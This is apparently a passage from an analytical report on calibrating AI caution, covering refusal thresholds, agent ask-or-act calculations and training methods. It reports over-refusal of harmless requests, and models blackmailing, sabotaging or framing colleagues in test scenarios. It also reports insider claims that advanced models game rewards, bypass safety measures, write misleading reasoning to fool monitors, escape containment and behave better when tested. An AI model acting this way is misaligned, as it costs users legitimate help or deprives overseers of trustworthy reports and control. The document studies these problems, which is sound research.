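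Some users are also trying to cause harm, and they adapt to whatever the model allows. Suppose that helping an attacker does 99 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, so the model should refuse a kind of request when more than 1% of those requests come from attackers. If attackers send 50 of 10,000 requests, their share is 0.5% and the model should answer. If they then learn that this wording works and send 150 more, their share rises to almost 2% and the model should refuse. A developer therefore has to estimate what the share will be once attackers have responded to the rule. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who lie to get opioids, but an attacker can try thousands of wordings in an afternoon.

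Models are much easier to test than doctors or regulators. Researchers can give a model the same request twice and change one detail, as Sun and colleagues did with 3,200 combinations of request and conversation length, whereas economists studying malpractice had to wait for a legislature to change the law. But test results may not match behavior in real use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, the model's self-harm score had fallen in tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses to users. It could not yet explain the difference and said it would investigate. Tests are also less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

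That last problem has no close equivalent in medicine. Patients can judge doctors partly by their training and by the motives doctors share with other people. Developers know much less about why a model acts as it does, and its skill in one task is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. This uncertainty is a reason to wait while researchers learn more.

### The case for more caution

Many people who work on the most advanced models think the main danger is too little caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described this concern. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies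 to stop training new models.

The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models show less of that reasoning, and some have written misleading versions that satisfy the people monitoring them. If both trends continue, developers will have weaker evidence of safety as the models become able to do more damage. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully".

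The risk threshold supports this argument. If a failure could do a million times as much harm as a success does good, a release is justified only when the chance of failure is below about one in a million. No developer can currently show that the chance is that low for a model it does not know how to control. If researchers use the delay to study the model, they will also probably learn something useful, as Kelsey did by asking questions about thalidomide.

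Mills relied on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check what happened in the internal tests. But self-protection does not convincingly explain what these employees said. They were arguing against releases that would earn their companies money, and anonymous critics get no public credit for being right. They also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

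Holding a model back also withholds its benefits. One of Anthropic's unreleased models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and similar models might help with medicine. Some insiders favour keeping the models inside the companies but giving outsiders access for particular work, such as science and mathematics. That would preserve some of the benefits, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

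The employees were mainly worried about whether to train and release models that people cannot control. A public chatbot that refuses a harmless question about archery does nothing to make such models easier to control. The two issues overlap when a developer's filters are imprecise, as with Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5, but the reason for a broad restriction ends once a more precise filter works.

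### Which lessons carry over

Drug approval is a good model for the decision to release a powerful AI system. In both cases the possible harm is widespread, and waiting can bring evidence but delays the benefits to people. The lesson from the FDA is to adjust the standard of proof to the stakes. A minor chatbot update might be released quickly, but a model that has escaped its developers' control in tests should meet a much stricter standard than companies would choose under commercial pressure alone.

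Everyday requests are more like medical care, where the same decision-maker can do too much for one patient and too little for another. Caps on damages often failed to change doctors' habits, so changes in liability may not fix a model's behaviour either. However, a developer can retrain a model directly, which a legislature cannot do with doctors.

The nuclear ratchet applies least well to AI agents, since developers have already loosened several restrictions. The danger of counting only one kind of error, found in all three professions, does apply. It may be worse for AI, because a doctor who is judged only on harm still sees the patients who need help, while a model learns from whatever its graders score.

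## How can an AI agent's caution be set by outcomes?

An agent can ask its user before it acts, an option the simple risk threshold leaves out. A question prevents some failures but takes the user's time, so it suits risks that are too high to ignore and too low to justify a refusal. A developer can work out the limits of that range from rough figures for success, failure and interruption.

### Acting, asking or refusing

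Suppose a user tells an agent to clear old files off a company's server. Success is worth 10, measured in minutes of people's time. Deleting files that people still need costs 500, and refusing brings nothing. If p is the probability of failure, acting is worth, on average,

10(1 − p) − 500p = 10 − 510p.

Asking costs 2 because it interrupts the user. Suppose the user spots 90% of the failures in advance and calls off the task, which then brings nothing, while the other 10% go ahead. Asking is worth

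10(1 − p) − 0.1 × 500p − 2 = 8 − 60p.

Acting and asking are equally good when 450p = 2, or p = 0.44%. Asking and refusing are equally good when p = 8/60, or 13.3%. The agent should therefore act when the risk is below 0.44%, ask when it is between 0.44% and 13.3%, and refuse when it is higher. An agent that could not ask should refuse whenever the risk is above 1.96% (10/510).

Now suppose the agent learned from a grader that counts failures in full but counts lost benefits and the time spent asking at a tenth of their true value. Acting scores 1 − 501p and asking scores 0.8 − 51p, so the threshold for asking falls to 0.04% and the threshold for refusing falls to 1.6%. The agent then wastes about 1.5 minutes by asking when it should act at a risk of 0.1%, and 5 minutes by refusing when it should ask at a risk of 5%.

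| Situation | Act below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| True costs | 0.44% | 13.3% |
| Grader counts lost benefits and asking at a tenth | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| A backup cuts the cost of failure to 20 | 11% | 67% |
| Same backup, but one failure in ten comes to light too late | 3.3% | 48% |
| The question waits overnight and costs 8 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| The user catches only 13.6% of failures | 1.96% | 1.96% |

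Being able to undo a failure easily makes the most difference. If the agent can restore the files from a backup, so that a failure wastes 20 minutes instead of 500, it should act without asking when the risk of failure is up to 11%. A backup that takes half a minute to make is worth making whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. But a backup only helps if somebody notices the failure before the backup is gone. If one failure in ten is noticed too late, the average failure wastes 68 minutes, and the agent should start asking when the risk reaches 3.3%.

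The first threshold is the cost of asking divided by the loss that asking would prevent if failure were certain, or 2/(0.9 × 500). It doesn't depend on the task's value, so a high-value task is no reason to skip the question unless asking would delay the task.

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in the Anthropic experiment described earlier. If users are that inattentive, asking is never the best option. In this example, users must catch more than about a fifth of failures for asking to be the best option at some level of risk. An agent that asks too often can make its users so inattentive that they catch fewer than that.

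### Rewarding help as well as safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by judging the model's answer instead of the user's intent. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, either to comply fully or to refuse. That model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, then refused a blunter request for the same facts.

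The new training allows three kinds of response. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative. One grader scores the response's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s.

A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

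To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They used the new method for one and trained the other to refuse. Human reviewers then compared the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30% of the time, and the two tied otherwise. The new model also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers considered clearly unsafe.

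These results suggest that a developer need not trade one error for the other. However, automated graders found that most of the gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the new model offered safe alternatives instead of flatly refusing. The gain on harmless prompts, which matters more for excessive caution, was small. The new model was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

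The formula handles severe failures poorly because its reward never falls below zero, so a catastrophe scores the same as a useless refusal. Suppose a full answer would score 1 for helpfulness but has a probability p of being a severe violation, while a safe partial answer would score 0.5. The full answer scores 1 − p on average, so the model should give it whenever p is below 50%. The partial answer would have to score 0.98 to reproduce the 1.96% threshold from the file example. If a developer wants the model to treat some failures as fifty times as bad as a success is good, they have to add a larger penalty or a separate rule.

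Judging a model's answers can also make it more cautious. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the fireworks question that o3 had answered. It offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead, which would have been less useful to a licensed technician than o3's answer.

The experiments used chat prompts, but partial help is harder to define for an agent. An agent asked to delete files could move them to a holding folder to be deleted later. But an agent that cancels a flight and then declines to book the replacement leaves the user worse off than if it had refused at the start.

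*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a narrower approach. It keeps the boundary for refusals where it is but steers them towards explanations and safe alternatives, which makes each refusal more useful. More useful refusals also justify refusing somewhat more often. In the file example, if a refusal with a good alternative is worth 3 instead of 0, the agent should refuse when the risk is above 8.3% instead of 13.3%.

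### Separating harmless requests from harmful ones

A model that cannot distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones will refuse some harmless requests or comply with some harmful ones, wherever its threshold is set. As described earlier, Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes because a model treats the two as similar. Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to push the model's internal representations of the two groups apart.

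Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from answering 34% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench to answering 71%, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 95% to 94%. Just adding harmless look-alikes to the safety training raised the share of harmless prompts it answered to only 53%.

Whether a loss of one percentage point in safety is acceptable depends on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sensitive-sounding requests are. The refined model would answer about 3,660 more of the harmless ones and mishandle one more harmful one. This is worthwhile unless one harmful answer does more than about 3,660 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, because Lu and colleagues report whole percentages. Another drawback is that an automated judge preferred the refined model's ordinary answers to the unrefined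 model's only 46% of the time, for both of the larger models tested.

A developer can also intervene while the model is writing. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. When Qwen3-8B received a question about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, the most likely first word was "I", the start of a refusal, at 61%, while "Sure" had a probability of 0.4%.

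In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) run the model twice, once with the user's question alone and once with the title's instruction added. The difference in word probabilities between the two runs shows which words lead towards a refusal. If both runs favour the same word with about the same confidence, their method makes refusal words more likely. Otherwise it makes them less likely.

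Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 29.5% to 19.2% on average across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues report that refusals of malicious prompts rose by 0.13 percentage points, but the averages in their results give a rise of about 0.07, with a slight fall on Llama3. When the program always made refusals less likely, instead of choosing when to intervene, refusals of harmless prompts fell further, to 14.8%, but refusals of malicious prompts also fell, by about two percentage points.

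The malicious prompts were a fairly easy test, since the unmodified models already refused more than 99% of them. Gemma2 still refused 63% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench after the change. The method also acts on the text of a reply, and a model that refuses in text may still take a forbidden action through its tools.

Both methods help a model recognise harmless requests, but neither adjusts the model's caution to the stakes. A model could become much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones and still apply the same caution to a $5 transfer as to a $5 million one.

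### Training with reasons

Developers cannot train an agent on every situation it will meet, so its caution has to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in scenarios where an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted correctly in both sets, so the further drop came from the explanations.

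They had similar success with far less data by training the model on examples of an assistant advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This training also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment. Training directly on situations like those in the test was less reliable, because it could reduce misbehaviour on the test without improving behaviour in other situations.

All three tests measure only wrong actions, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether the training made the model more hesitant with legitimate work. Most of the experiments also used smaller or older Claude models.

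| Method | Excessive caution | Insufficient caution |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion training | Reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons, less helpful in 30% | Safe responses 90%, compared with 87% |
| Contrastive refinement (Qwen2.5-7B) | Harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% | Harmful prompts handled safely fell from 95% to 94% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | Harmless prompts refused fell from 29.5% to 19.2% | Malicious prompts refused stayed above 99% |
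| Training with reasons | The three tests do not measure it | Harmful actions fell from 22% to about 3% |

Training a model on the reasons for declining requests might also reduce excessive caution. A model that has learned that assistants decline requests about poisons has no basis for helping a worried parent whose child has swallowed one, unless it has also learned why they decline. It can then infer that the reason does not apply. Researchers could test this by giving a model trained with reasons the same harmless look-alikes that Lu and colleagues used.

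### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its models on documents about its constitution, a public statement of how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large set of such documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications. What a company writes about caution can therefore affect how its models act.

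Anthropic wrote in the January 2026 version of its constitution that failing to help usually has significant downsides, and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm. For long tasks, it told Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for people, such as making its choices easy to reverse. It also told Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The file example supports this advice, because a question is worth asking at a much lower risk when the next step is permanent.

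OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The revision is based on five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation". Under the Spec, minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

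*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model fails people in cases they did not anticipate if it follows their instructions only literally, but risks paternalism if it privately decides what they "really" want. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This limits how far an agent may weigh outcomes on someone's behalf, because the user decides how much a damaged friendship matters, just as a patient decides how much weight to give the risk of a bleed.

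The closest guidance on irreversible damage concerns side effects. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) listed controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, along with expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described agents that fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their effects on the real world. This is close to the rule in the file example, since an agent can settle minor details alone and save its questions for steps that could do lasting damage.

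The October revision lets users override the principle on side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that an AI model he consulted predicted little change in practice. Letting users override the principle makes sense when the user bears the loss. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to work quickly in a disposable copy of a project can accept more risk than OpenAI would choose. It makes less sense when an agent might delete other people's records, because the user then bears only part of the harm.

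Mowshowitz contrasts the rules in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they are of little use for hard cases. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that explanations matter more than examples of correct behaviour, such examples are even less useful without reasons.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

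### Remedies from the professions

Developers could also borrow remedies from nuclear safety, drug review and medicine, although most of the evidence for them comes from the professions rather than AI.

Just as the NRC sets a price for averting a person-rem of radiation exposure, an AI developer could publish the value it places on a minute of a user's time, a lost file or a leaked password, and use those values to grade its model. Outsiders could then check whether the model's refusals match them. Safe-completion training comes closest to a test of this idea, but its trade-off is built into two scores without units, and the main experiments compared it with refusal training, not with different trade-offs. Nuclear plants often spent more than the official price because they feared inspectors. Published values for AI would probably fail in the same way if the developer graded the model on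 something else.

A developer can also set a risk threshold below which the agent does not need to take further precautions. The simplest version is a list of actions that never need approval, such as reading a file or editing a copy. OpenAI did something similar when it rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The model may now discuss a sensitive subject unless its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it can describe car thieves' methods in general terms. OpenAI tested this standard only together with the rest of its new training, so the standard's own effect is unknown. An attacker can evade a risk threshold by splitting a harmful job into steps that each fall below it, so the agent has to judge related steps together.

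Deadlines with later monitoring would suit agents that work while their users are away. An agent could wait ten minutes for an answer, then do whatever part of the task it can reverse and record its choice for the user to review. It should not do the rest just because the deadline has passed, since drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. None of the methods described above involves an agent waiting for a reply, so they don't show whether this remedy works.

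Protection for following clear rules may work better for models than it did for doctors. A doctor who follows a guideline can still face years of litigation before the guideline protects them. A model's answers are judged only by a grader, which can give full marks for safety to any answer that complies with the written policy. Safe-completion training already does this, although Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much it contributed to the results. A model trained this way could learn to follow the policy even when the harm is foreseeable. If a policy permits deleting files older than a year, an agent should still stop when it finds that one of them is the company's only copy of a contract.

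Scheduled review would give each restriction an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone renews it. Before that date, the developer could take a random sample of lower-risk requests and have the filter record which ones it would have blocked, without blocking them. The developer could then compare those cases with similar blocked ones to learn what the filter prevented and what users lost because of it. For filters against biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer would have to run the comparison on test prompts instead. Anthropic's retraining of its biology filter was a single decision, so it did not test regular review.

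### When a fixed rule is safer

All these calculations depend on a probability, which agents may estimate badly. Suppose the agent in the file example thinks the risk is 0.3% when it is really 3%. It acts, with an expected loss of 5.3, when asking would have been worth 6.2, so the mistake leaves it 11.5 worse off. If it thinks the risk is 3% when it is really 0.3%, it asks unnecessarily and is only 0.65 worse off. An agent whose estimates are unreliable should therefore lean towards asking.

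Graders can be wrong as well. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing preference model, which scores answers in training, to pick examples of good conduct. The results were worse than with a simple check that the assistant had behaved well. The researchers think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations. A developer who relies on a grader like that could set the right penalties and still get the wrong behaviour.

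One alternative is a fixed rule, such as always asking before a permanent deletion. Suppose nine tasks in ten carry a 0.1% risk and the tenth carries a 5% risk. An agent that can tell them apart acts on the low-risk tasks and asks about the high-risk ones, for an average value of 9.0 per task. An agent that always asks averages 7.6. The first agent does better unless it mistakes more than about two thirds of the high-risk tasks for low-risk ones.

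This result depends on the size of the loss from a failure. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, asking would be better than acting even for the safer tasks, and the agent would gain nothing by trying to identify them. The rule also works only if users read the agent's questions. A developer could require a second person to approve permanent deletions, or delay them by a day so that people could undo a mistake.

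Sometimes nobody knows how large the harm could be. Suppose a failure usually causes a loss of 500 units but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of a million. The average loss is then about 10,500, and the agent should ask whenever the risk of failure is above 0.02%. If the chance of the million-unit loss is 0.1% instead, the average is about 1,500 and the threshold rises to 0.15%. The threshold depends almost entirely on the chance of the largest loss, which is the figure people know least about. If the possible harm has no upper limit, the formula gives a threshold of zero, which would forbid nearly everything. A short list of prohibited actions is more useful in such cases, because it rules out the worst outcomes without making the agent too cautious in ordinary work.

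Fixed rules also protect an agent from being talked into a mistake. A user who wants it to leak customer records can claim that the records are fake, that a manager has approved the request, or that people will die if the agent delays. Each claim changes the agent's estimate of the harm or benefit of complying. The agent doesn't need that estimate if a rule forbids anyone to export the records without a separate approval.

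An agent can mislead itself in the same way if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it is 90% sure that the files are not real, so it counts the harm of deleting them at a tenth of its full value but still expects full credit for finishing the job. It would then act without asking at risks up to 4.4%, ten times the correct level. The October 2026 Model Spec requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise.
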